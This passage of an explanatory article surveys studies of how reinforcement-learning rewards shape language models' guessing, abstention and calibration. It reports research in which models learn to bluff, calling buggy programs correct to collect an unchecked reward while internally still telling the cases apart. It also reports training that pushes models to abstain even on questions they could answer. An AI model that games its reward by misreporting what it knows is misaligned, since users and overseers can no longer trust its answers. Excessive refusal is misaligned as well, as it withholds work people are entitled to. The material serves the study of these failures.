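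Their argument concerns the tests that developers use to judge models, but an outcome reward applies the same scoring during training. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times with GRPO. One rollout gives the right answer, three give wrong answers and four end in "I don't know". The right answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other seven gets −0.38, so the update treats "I don't know" the same as a false answer. But when the model is unsure, it can only choose whether to attempt an answer. The four attempts have a combined advantage of +1.51 and the four abstentions −1.51, so training makes attempts more common, even though three of the four were wrong.

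The pressure to guess comes from questions on which guesses sometimes succeed, because a group of answers with no right answer in it gives no training signal. The calculation doesn't show whether the model will also learn to guess on questions it can't answer at all.

The reward also isn't where false statements begin. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces them even when the training text contains no errors. A model that assigned high probability only to valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. Where that sorting is hard, errors in writing must follow. Their simplest bound is

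$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is how often its probabilities misclassify statements from an even mix of valid and invalid ones. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and $\delta$ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. Birthdays are a bad case, because they follow no pattern and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

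The guessing argument has several weaknesses as an account of real models. It is a theoretical argument about the best response to a scoring rule, and a trained model may never reach that response. Training experiments are needed to show that the reward changes a model's behaviour. Other parts of post-training can discourage guessing, as when OpenAI's contractors marked down InstructGPT's invented material. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and leaves out other ways to express doubt, such as hedging or asking a question. They also note that a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a better expected score than admitting doubt when the search finds nothing useful. Search-R1's exact-match reward left this incentive in place.

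### Lost refusals

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models that get into the habit of answering also answer questions that have no answer. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO and rewarding only correct answers. The prompts included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every training problem had an answer, so writing "I don't know" never earned a reward.

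The researchers made the test problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or blur a necessary part of existing ones. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the starting point, the problem has many solutions. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which also fits the average.

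On a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% afterwards. The models were already poor at refusing before training, with average refusal rates between zero and 20%.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives percentages for models trained without and with these problems. The factual questions come from SelfAware, a set of questions that people cannot answer, such as where all the aliens are. The last column gives accuracy on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), averaged over eight runs.

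| Model | Unanswerable mathematics, refused | Unanswerable factual questions, refused | AMC, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |

A small share of unanswerable problems was enough to teach three of the four models to refuse, but the smallest model needed 30%. Yin and colleagues found that trained models increasingly invent missing tools. These results support the simplest explanation, that their training never rewarded declining.

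Accuracy fell only slightly on most tests, but it fell by 7 to 10 points on the AMC for the three Qwen models. The two researchers who checked a sample of the data also found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had not produced a proper unanswerable problem, so training sometimes rewarded a refusal for no good reason. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned either to recognize them or to refuse factual questions in general. Testing it on answerable factual questions would distinguish the two.

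### Conflicting comparisons of reasoning models

A model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily have less factual knowledge. Two papers compared released models to test whether reasoning models also make more factual errors, and they reached opposite conclusions about DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the general model built on the same base. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that R1 hallucinated more than V3, while *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 was more accurate. In the table, higher scores are better.

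| Test | Tested by | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | Li and Ng | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HalluQA (similar questions in Chinese) | Li and Ng | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| HaluEval (choosing the true answer of two) | Li and Ng | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Yao and colleagues | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Yao and colleagues | 76.8 | 79.0 |

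Both results can be correct, because the tests measure different things. Yao and colleagues scored SimpleQA and TriviaQA by counting correct answers, so an error and an abstention scored the same. TruthfulQA counts untruthful answers, so a model can do well by declining to answer. A model that recalls more facts and also guesses more often could improve on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and get worse on TruthfulQA.

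Some of Li and Ng's other scores are hard to interpret as false beliefs. On HaluEval, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces scored 11.6%, while random guessing would score about 50%. A model would have to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently, so it seems more likely that many of its responses never reached a valid choice and were counted as errors. OpenAI's o1 is an exception to Li and Ng's general conclusion, because it did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. But Yao and colleagues note that, one generation later, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1.

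Li and Ng read 200 of the HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They suspect this happens because the reward depends only on the final answer. But the sample left out questions that V3 got wrong and R1 got right, so it can't show whether reasoning did more harm than good. Their theoretical analysis has a similar gap. It shows, for example, that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. This explains why an error can persist through training, but not why errors would become more common.

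Yao and colleagues think the training method is decisive. All four models trained with both a cold start and reinforcement learning beat their non-reasoning counterparts on both tests. Three models trained by reinforcement learning alone mostly did worse. On TriviaQA, the model from Yu and colleagues' DAPO experiments fell from 64.1% to 58.5%, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5%. Five models trained only to imitate a stronger model's traces also did worse on average, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

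A 30-point drop probably overstates how much the model forgot. Yao and colleagues describe two behaviors that can lead a model to answer wrongly even when it still has the relevant knowledge. The model may repeat the same flawed idea in several attempts that look different, or give a final answer that doesn't match the reasoning before it. Both behaviors were more common in models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and models trained only by imitation were also prone to repetition. In both groups, the probability a model gave to its answer also became a poorer guide to whether the answer was right.

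But the cold start can't be the whole explanation. R1-Zero had no cold start, yet by DeepSeek's own figures it answered as many SimpleQA questions correctly as the finished R1. Yao and colleagues didn't test R1-Zero, and the models in their groups also differed in developer, size and training data. One of the four successful comparisons was between Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on and with it switched off, so it measures the effect of writing a trace, not of training.

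The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) makes the general objection that such pairs of models differ in data and optimization as well as rewards. It proposes starting from one checkpoint and changing only the reward, with several runs of each version. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), calls the effect on hallucination debated but reports that reinforcement learning systematically makes models less likely to abstain from answering. The released models in these comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are better evidence about training methods than about current products.

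### Training from the same starting point

Experiments that compare a model before and after training avoid some of these problems and suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task. Recall can improve when the training questions are factual. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 23.5% to 31.4% on PopQA. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 29.5% on Natural Questions, so learning the expected form of an answer is unlikely to explain the gain there. Two other models improved similarly.

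None of the three models improved clearly on SimpleQA, where scores stayed between about 4% and 5%. One would expect this if the reward mainly strengthens facts the model can already sometimes recall. The same limit may help explain why Tülu 3's PopQA score did not change after training with verifiable rewards, which came mostly from mathematics and instruction following.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on questions that require combining facts from several supplied documents. For some questions, one of the necessary documents was missing, and the correct response was "I don't know". The paper classed each response as correct, a refusal of an answerable question, or a hallucination, which here means any other answer. With GRPO and a reward for correct responses only, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct responses rose from 67.8% to 82.8%, and its hallucinations fell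 slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hallucinations fell from 30.4% to 16.1%.

An outcome reward therefore doesn't always increase false answers. In this case the documents usually contained the answer, and the model was rewarded for admitting ignorance when they didn't. The reward still encouraged guessing, and Qwen's needless refusals fell from 16.0% to 2.8%. Nearly all of its remaining failures were false answers.

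A model can also answer more questions correctly while supporting its answers less well. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions from evidence and rated its responses on five qualities. Rewarding only the final answer raised the rating for correctness by 0.60 and lowered the rating for factual support by 0.43. The combined score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, which hid the decline in support. The paper attributes that decline to the model increasingly answering from memory. Such answers may be true, but a reader can't check them against the documents. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support to 4.55 and left correctness about the same.

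### Checking facts inside the trace

The faithfulness reward in MedAgent-R1 is one of several attempts to base rewards partly on whether the trace is true. Li and Ng proposed another, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization), in the same paper as their comparison of released models. FSPO splits the trace into sentences, and a separate model compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages that come with the question. Sentence $j$ gets a score $f_j$ of 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with remarks such as "wait".

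These scores affect the update in two ways. Their average is added to the reward for the final answer. After GRPO has computed the advantage $A$ of the whole rollout, FSPO also adjusts it for each sentence:

$$\hat A_j=\begin{cases}|A| & \text{if } f_j=1,\\ -|A| & \text{if } f_j=-1,\\ A & \text{if } f_j=0.\end{cases}$$

Training therefore makes a supported sentence more likely even when the final answer is wrong, and a contradicted sentence less likely even when the answer is right. In the Canberra example, it would penalize the claim about the largest city without reducing the credit for the rest of the trace.

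Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. Any outcome reward for mathematics would have produced some of the MATH-500 gain, but Li and Ng report that FSPO stayed ahead of ordinary GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval throughout training.

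As a side effect, the sentence-level rule encourages true statements whether or not they help answer the question. Suppose a true but useless sentence appears in all eight rollouts on a question, two of them right and six wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives the sentence an advantage of +1.73 in each right rollout and −0.58 in each wrong one, and these cancel out. If FSPO starts from the same advantages, it makes all eight positive, and they add up to about +6.9.

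In *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini breaks the trace into individual factual claims and compares each with entries retrieved from a knowledge base. The fraction of supported claims becomes part of the reward. A correct final answer adds 2 points, an explicit refusal adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Correct formatting adds another point, and incorrect formatting subtracts one. Unlike FSPO, KnowRL gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so a false claim lowers the credit for the whole trace.

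Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model, originally trained on R1's traces, on 300 SimpleQA questions. Over training, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, which they present as a large reduction in hallucination, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. That leaves 5 correct answers both before and after. The model became more honest by replacing about 60 false answers with refusals, but it didn't get better at answering the questions.

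Their comparison of different rewards suggests that the fact check contributed little to this. The table gives the results on the same questions, in percent.

| Reward | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0 | 24.0 |
| Format and fact check | 80.7 | 17.3 |
| Format and final answer | 60.7 | 37.3 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| All three, but refusing costs a point | 78.7 | 20.3 |

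Adding the fact check alone to the other two rewards raised wrong answers on a Chinese version of SimpleQA from 41.0% to 58.3%. One possible reason is that a trace without factual claims scores zero on the check, so a model that immediately says it doesn't know loses that part of the reward. Most of the benefit came from rewarding refusals. Ignoring the fact check, an answer that is right with probability $p$ scores $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average and a refusal scores 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only if $p$ is above two thirds. But *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found that a model can stop attempting problems when the reward for "I don't know" is too high.

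KnowRL had a small and inconsistent effect on reasoning. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, this model fell from 40.9% to 36.9%, while a second 7-billion-parameter model rose from 37.4% to 42.4%. When Ren and colleagues averaged scores over five more varied responses per question, both models improved slightly with KnowRL.

FaithRL, proposed by Gui and colleagues, checks whether each step is relevant as well as true. Each training question comes with a list of the documents needed to answer it, and a verifier model accepts a step only if all the information it uses comes from those documents. In a rollout with a positive advantage, accepted steps get full credit, while rejected steps, including true but irrelevant ones, get none. In a rollout with a negative advantage, only the rejected steps are penalized.

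The payment for the outcome depends on the model's record before training. If it answered a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and hallucinated on a share $y_0$, then

$$R=\begin{cases}y_0 & \text{for a correct response},\\ 0 & \text{for a needless refusal},\\ -x_0 & \text{for a hallucination}.\end{cases}$$

Attempting a question that has an answer raises the model's expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. Untrained Llama was correct on 54.1% of the training questions ($x_0$) and hallucinated on 32.8% ($y_0$), which would put the threshold at 62%.

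Gui and colleagues also retrained the same two models with FSPO and KnowRL. The table gives the averages over three sets of questions, in percent, with correct refusals counted as correct responses.

| Training | Llama, correct | Llama, hallucinated | Qwen, correct | Qwen, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 80.7 | 16.1 | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| FSPO | 73.0 | 11.8 | 66.0 | 18.3 |
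| KnowRL | 78.7 | 17.7 | 75.8 | 20.1 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 7.3 |

FaithRL roughly halved Qwen's hallucinations compared with the plain outcome reward, while giving almost as many correct responses. FSPO and KnowRL led to more hallucinations and fewer correct responses on Qwen than the plain reward did. Researchers testing rival methods may not find the best settings for them, and these tasks suit FaithRL, which needs training questions with labelled evidence. Still, the results suggest that checking facts in the trace doesn't automatically make the answers more truthful.

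The share of Qwen's reasoning steps that relied only on the necessary evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training with FaithRL, but hardly changed with GRPO. This shows that a process reward can change the reasoning a model writes before its answer, though the measure is close to what the training rewarded. Checking the steps added about 14% to the computing time.

When Gui and colleagues tested the two parts of FaithRL separately on Qwen, changing only the rewards reduced hallucinations from 14.4% to 8.8%, but correct responses also fell, from 82.8% to 79.8%. The step check alone reduced hallucinations only to 12.0%, with 77.8% of responses correct. The change in rewards accounts for most of the reduction in hallucinations, and adding the step check recovered most of the lost correct responses.

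## Rewards that pay for admitting ignorance or proving a claim

FaithRL reduced false answers mainly by changing what a wrong answer and a refusal earned. The simplest reward of this kind pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away $c$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{answer}]=p-c(1-p),$$

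which is above zero only if $p>c/(1+c)$. With $c=0$, every guess is worth making. With $c=1$, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. For $c=3$ the threshold is 75%, and for $c=9$ it is 90%.

In the earlier example of eight rollouts, with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, a reward for right answers alone made attempts more common. With $c=1$, the right answer gets +1.89, each wrong one −1.13 and each abstention +0.38. The attempts now add up to −1.51, so training makes abstentions more common. Groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer gave no signal before the penalty, and the model now learns from them to abstain.

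Describing the penalty in the prompt doesn't have the same effect as training with it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Newer models may respond better to such prompts.

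### Right, wrong and abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two models with GRPO and a penalty of $c=1$. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The "right answers only" reward treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

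| Documents | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Yes | Right answers only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| No | No training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No | Right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The model rewarded only for right answers gave the most right answers and never abstained. With documents, the TruthRL model abstained on about 37 more questions in every hundred and gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. When it answered, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the other trained model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

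Wei and colleagues score each model's truthfulness as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score can be misleading on its own, because a model that refuses every question scores 0, while the untrained Llama scored −16.4 with documents. They tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, which set the threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, as the reward increased, abstentions rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their truthfulness score weights the three outcomes exactly as that reward does. A developer who considers errors more harmful might prefer +0.5.

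### Too much abstention

Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, a supervised method. R-Tuning samples 256 answers to each training question, changes the target answer to "I don't know" if none of them is right, and trains the model to imitate the targets. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the untrained Llama solved 83.0%. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it refused 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. After TruthRL, it refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%. So TruthRL's reward didn't teach a general habit of refusing, although the untrained model already solved most of these problems, so few of them called for a refusal.

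A reward can cause the same failure if the penalty for wrong answers is too high. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model for each of several penalties on the harder problems in MATH. With no penalty, the model got about 89% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers, to 6.25%, and lowered the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems.

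They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, abstentions on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. At step 80, the first run would have seemed to be failing in the same way.

An abstention does less harm if another model can take over. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues first asked the model trained with the highest penalty, then passed each question it declined to the next strictest. The chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote among 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty. But it got 10% wrong, because the last model almost never abstains. Training a single model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt worked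 poorly. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 across the separate models.

### Paying for honest confidence

An abstention tells the user only that the model's confidence was below a threshold that the developer chose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state a probability $q$ that its answer is right. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

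$$R=a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, the squared term is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so the average penalty is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. Stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30, and stating 50% gives 0.25. If the real chance is $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the average penalty is $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$. The first term is fixed once the model has chosen an answer, and the second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$.

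A model could also get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The reward for being right removes the incentive to do this. With honest confidence the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which is 0.49 for the 70% answer and 0 for the deliberate error. Some other scoring rules, such as a logarithmic penalty, don't remove the incentive. Under that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, which is less than the 0 for the deliberate error.

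Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that came with supporting paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent and this gap in percentage points. The last two columns show averages over six tests that the model had not trained on.

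| Reward in training | HotpotQA, right | HotpotQA, gap | Other tests, right | Other tests, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model in the second row seems to give every answer full confidence, because its gap equals its error rate on both HotpotQA (37%) and the other tests (46%). Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence narrowed the HotpotQA gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

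Training on mathematics gave a similar result. RLCR solved 72.7% of the problems, compared with 72.9% for the ordinary reward, and reduced the gap from 26 points to 10. On tests outside mathematics, the gap was 25 points instead of 49, and accuracy was 50.9% instead of 52.5%. When the researchers first trained the model on 500 worked analyses of uncertainty, the gap on these tests fell to 18 points, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

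A well-calibrated model may still be unable to pick out its own mistakes. A model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. On HotpotQA, a model trained with RLCR gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar tests, it also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

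A model trained with RLCR always answers, so it has no abstention rate unless a user ignores answers below a chosen confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues applied such a cutoff to a model trained in the same style on MATH. They found that their own models, which were trained with the penalty, scored higher whenever errors lowered the score.

### A claim that no test can confirm

All of these rewards rely on a checker that can determine whether an answer is right. Bottman and Oblomkov study cases in which the checker can confirm one answer but not the other. A model is given a Python function and must decide whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which can be checked by running the function. No finite set of tests can confirm that a function is correct, so under a reward based on tests, the model is also rewarded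 for answering "correct" when the tests miss a bug.

For example, one function should return the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression, $a+(n-1)d$, but the researchers changed $n-1$ to $n-2$. With $a=1$, $n=5$ and $d=2$, it returns 7 instead of 9, so these inputs are a valid counterexample. The researchers gave the answer "correct" a reward of $b$ on every program without running any tests, so that each planted bug represented a bug that tests miss. A valid counterexample received a reward of $r$, and an invalid one received no reward.

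On a buggy program, the model can bluff by answering "correct", which always earns $b$. If its counterexamples succeed at rate $p$, looking for the bug earns $pr$ on average. GRPO reinforces whichever does better than the group average, so the simple prediction is that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

The main code model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, had $p=0.735$ before reinforcement learning, so $r/b$ has to exceed $1/0.735$, or about 1.36. The table gives the results, in percent, of 100 training steps at four payoff ratios. "Lowest" is the lowest value measured during training.

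| $pr/b$ | Bugs reported, lowest | Bugs reported, end | Correct programs called correct, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 39 | 97 |
| 2.00 | 50 | 74 | 79 |
| 3.00 | 87 | 93 | 45 |

Below the threshold, the model stopped reporting bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups with different tasks and models, and every run that started above 1 ended with honesty above 20%. The rule doesn't explain why the run at 1.25 first fell to zero, or why the run at 3.00 went wrong on correct programs.

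### Why the threshold moves during training

The drop at 1.25 comes from the correct programs in the training set. On these, "correct" is the right answer, and training quickly makes it more common. The model doesn't keep its verdicts on the two kinds of program separate, so it also starts calling buggy programs correct. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only if

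$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,\qquad \kappa=s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate on the buggy programs where the model still varies its verdict. $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how much the verdicts vary on buggy and correct programs, respectively. Each is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over those programs, where $h$ is the probability that the model calls a program buggy, so a program that always gets the same verdict adds nothing. The factor $s$ measures how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program.

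For the code model, $\kappa$ was about 0.92 at the start, so the initial threshold was near $pr/b=2.1$. As the model becomes consistent on correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and the threshold falls towards 1. In the run at 1.25, the model was therefore below the threshold at first and above it later. When the researchers trained on buggy programs alone at the same ratio, the drop disappeared and the model reported 92% of bugs after ten steps, but by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy.

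The success rate also changes, because a model rewarded only for valid evidence gets better at producing it. To measure this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov used a second task in Datalog, a simple logic language. The model receives facts and rules and has to say whether a statement follows from them. They rewarded "it follows" even without a proof, but "it doesn't follow" earned $r$ only if the model also listed everything that does follow.

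Their control was a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the evidence was valid. The lottery and the checker therefore gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. At $pr/b=0.95$, just below the threshold, the share of honest verdicts fell in all four checker runs and then recovered, ending at 68–85%. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1% or less.

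In the runs with the checker, $p$ rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. With $b=0.6$ and $r=0.737$, honest work at first earned less than a bluff, averaging 0.57, but by the end it earned more, averaging 0.64. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because each bluff also leaves one fewer attempt to learn from. At $pr/b=0.80$, the runs with the checker also collapsed, because the model stopped making honest attempts before they had improved enough.

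The collapsed Datalog models could still distinguish the two kinds of case internally. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activity before training, then applied it unchanged after training. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. The word "bluff" therefore seems fair, at least on this task, because training changed the models' answers much more than the information behind them.

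### Paying too much, and paying generously first

Raising the reward for counterexamples too far does harm. Training on buggy programs pushes the model towards answering "buggy" in general, and above a certain reward ratio this outweighs what it learns from the correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that the limit should be about 2.2 for both of their code models. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about the same as before training. At 3, the figures were 45% and 52%. If the researchers had measured only how many bugs the models reported, a ratio of 3 would have looked best.

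Because the threshold moves, a developer could start with a large reward for valid evidence and reduce it once the model's success rate is high enough to keep $pr/b>1$ at the smaller reward. On a harder version of the Datalog task, the researchers first trained a model with a reward only for valid proofs and lists, which raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward that would have put $pr/b$ at 0.92 for the original model. In three runs, the model's share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. When they trained the original model with that reward from the start, the share dropped to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

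The schedule was tested only on Datalog, where both answers can come with evidence. A developer could avoid the problem there by never rewarding an unproved claim, and the models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained this way stayed at least 90% honest. The schedule would be more useful for code, where one of the two answers can't be proved, but nobody knows yet whether it works there.

Some of the other results are also preliminary. The paper is a new preprint, and its models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers planted the bugs and generated the logic problems themselves, and they ran each setting for the code models only once. Near the threshold, repeated runs of the same Datalog setting sometimes ended differently.

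### When "I don't know" is the easy answer

The same rule covers abstention with the roles reversed. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect GRPO, because subtracting the group average cancels it. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer are therefore equivalent to $1+c$, $c$ and 0. Now "I don't know" is the claim that is always rewarded without a check, so $b=c$, and an answer is the attempt that receives $r=1+c$ if it is right. The condition $pr/b>1$ becomes $p>c/(1+c)$. A model that collapses in this setting outputs "I don't know" even for questions it could answer correctly.

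Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with several penalties. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were correct, so the critical penalty was $0.701/0.299=2.34$. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% and 3% of the test problems in two runs. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering those. This model seems to have learned to abstain everywhere because its average success rate was low.

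At a penalty of 2.93, slightly above the critical value, the model still answered 94% of the problems. It needed 75% accuracy and reached it within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the same race explains the results of Mohamadi and colleagues on logic puzzles, where abstention was temporary at a penalty of 10 and permanent at 20. They didn't run the lottery control for abstention, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

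GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose one of eight rollouts attempts an answer and the other seven abstain. The attempt's advantage is +2.65 if the answer is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Training then favors attempting whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty of 3 to require 75%. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division, and Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which also omits it, on the puzzles. TruthRL kept the division, but its intended threshold was 50% anyway.

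### Open-ended questions

These experiments used questions with known answers or evidence that the researchers could check exactly. Mohamadi and colleagues leave tasks without exact checking to future work, and Bottman and Oblomkov say that open-ended tasks are untested. Some evidence suggests that the training transfers between kinds of question. TruthRL's training on factual questions didn't make the model refuse mathematics questions, and RLCR improved calibration on unfamiliar tests, but the tests in both cases also had definite answers.

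Open-ended questions usually need a model as judge, and its mistakes change the threshold for guessing. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and the judge accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. A guess with a 40% chance of being right then has a 52% chance of passing, so guessing earns more on average than admitting ignorance. A judge that accepts more wrong answers on some topics would encourage more guessing on those topics.

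A long reply also doesn't fit the categories of right, wrong and abstaining. Advice about a medical condition might contain 18 true statements and two false ones. If the judge counts the whole reply as wrong, training could push the model to refuse or to write something too vague to be marked wrong. If the judge counts it as right, training doesn't penalize the two errors. A developer could ask for a confidence level or evidence for each statement, but that requires the kind of fact check used in FSPO and KnowRL, which didn't reliably reduce false answers. And for many claims, such as a prediction about how a treatment will work for one patient, no evidence available during training would show whether the claim is true.

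## New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

Training taught the Datalog models to bluff but left most of the information behind their answers intact. Many researchers think that even when outcome rewards improve a model, they usually create no new abilities and only make the model use its existing ones more reliably.

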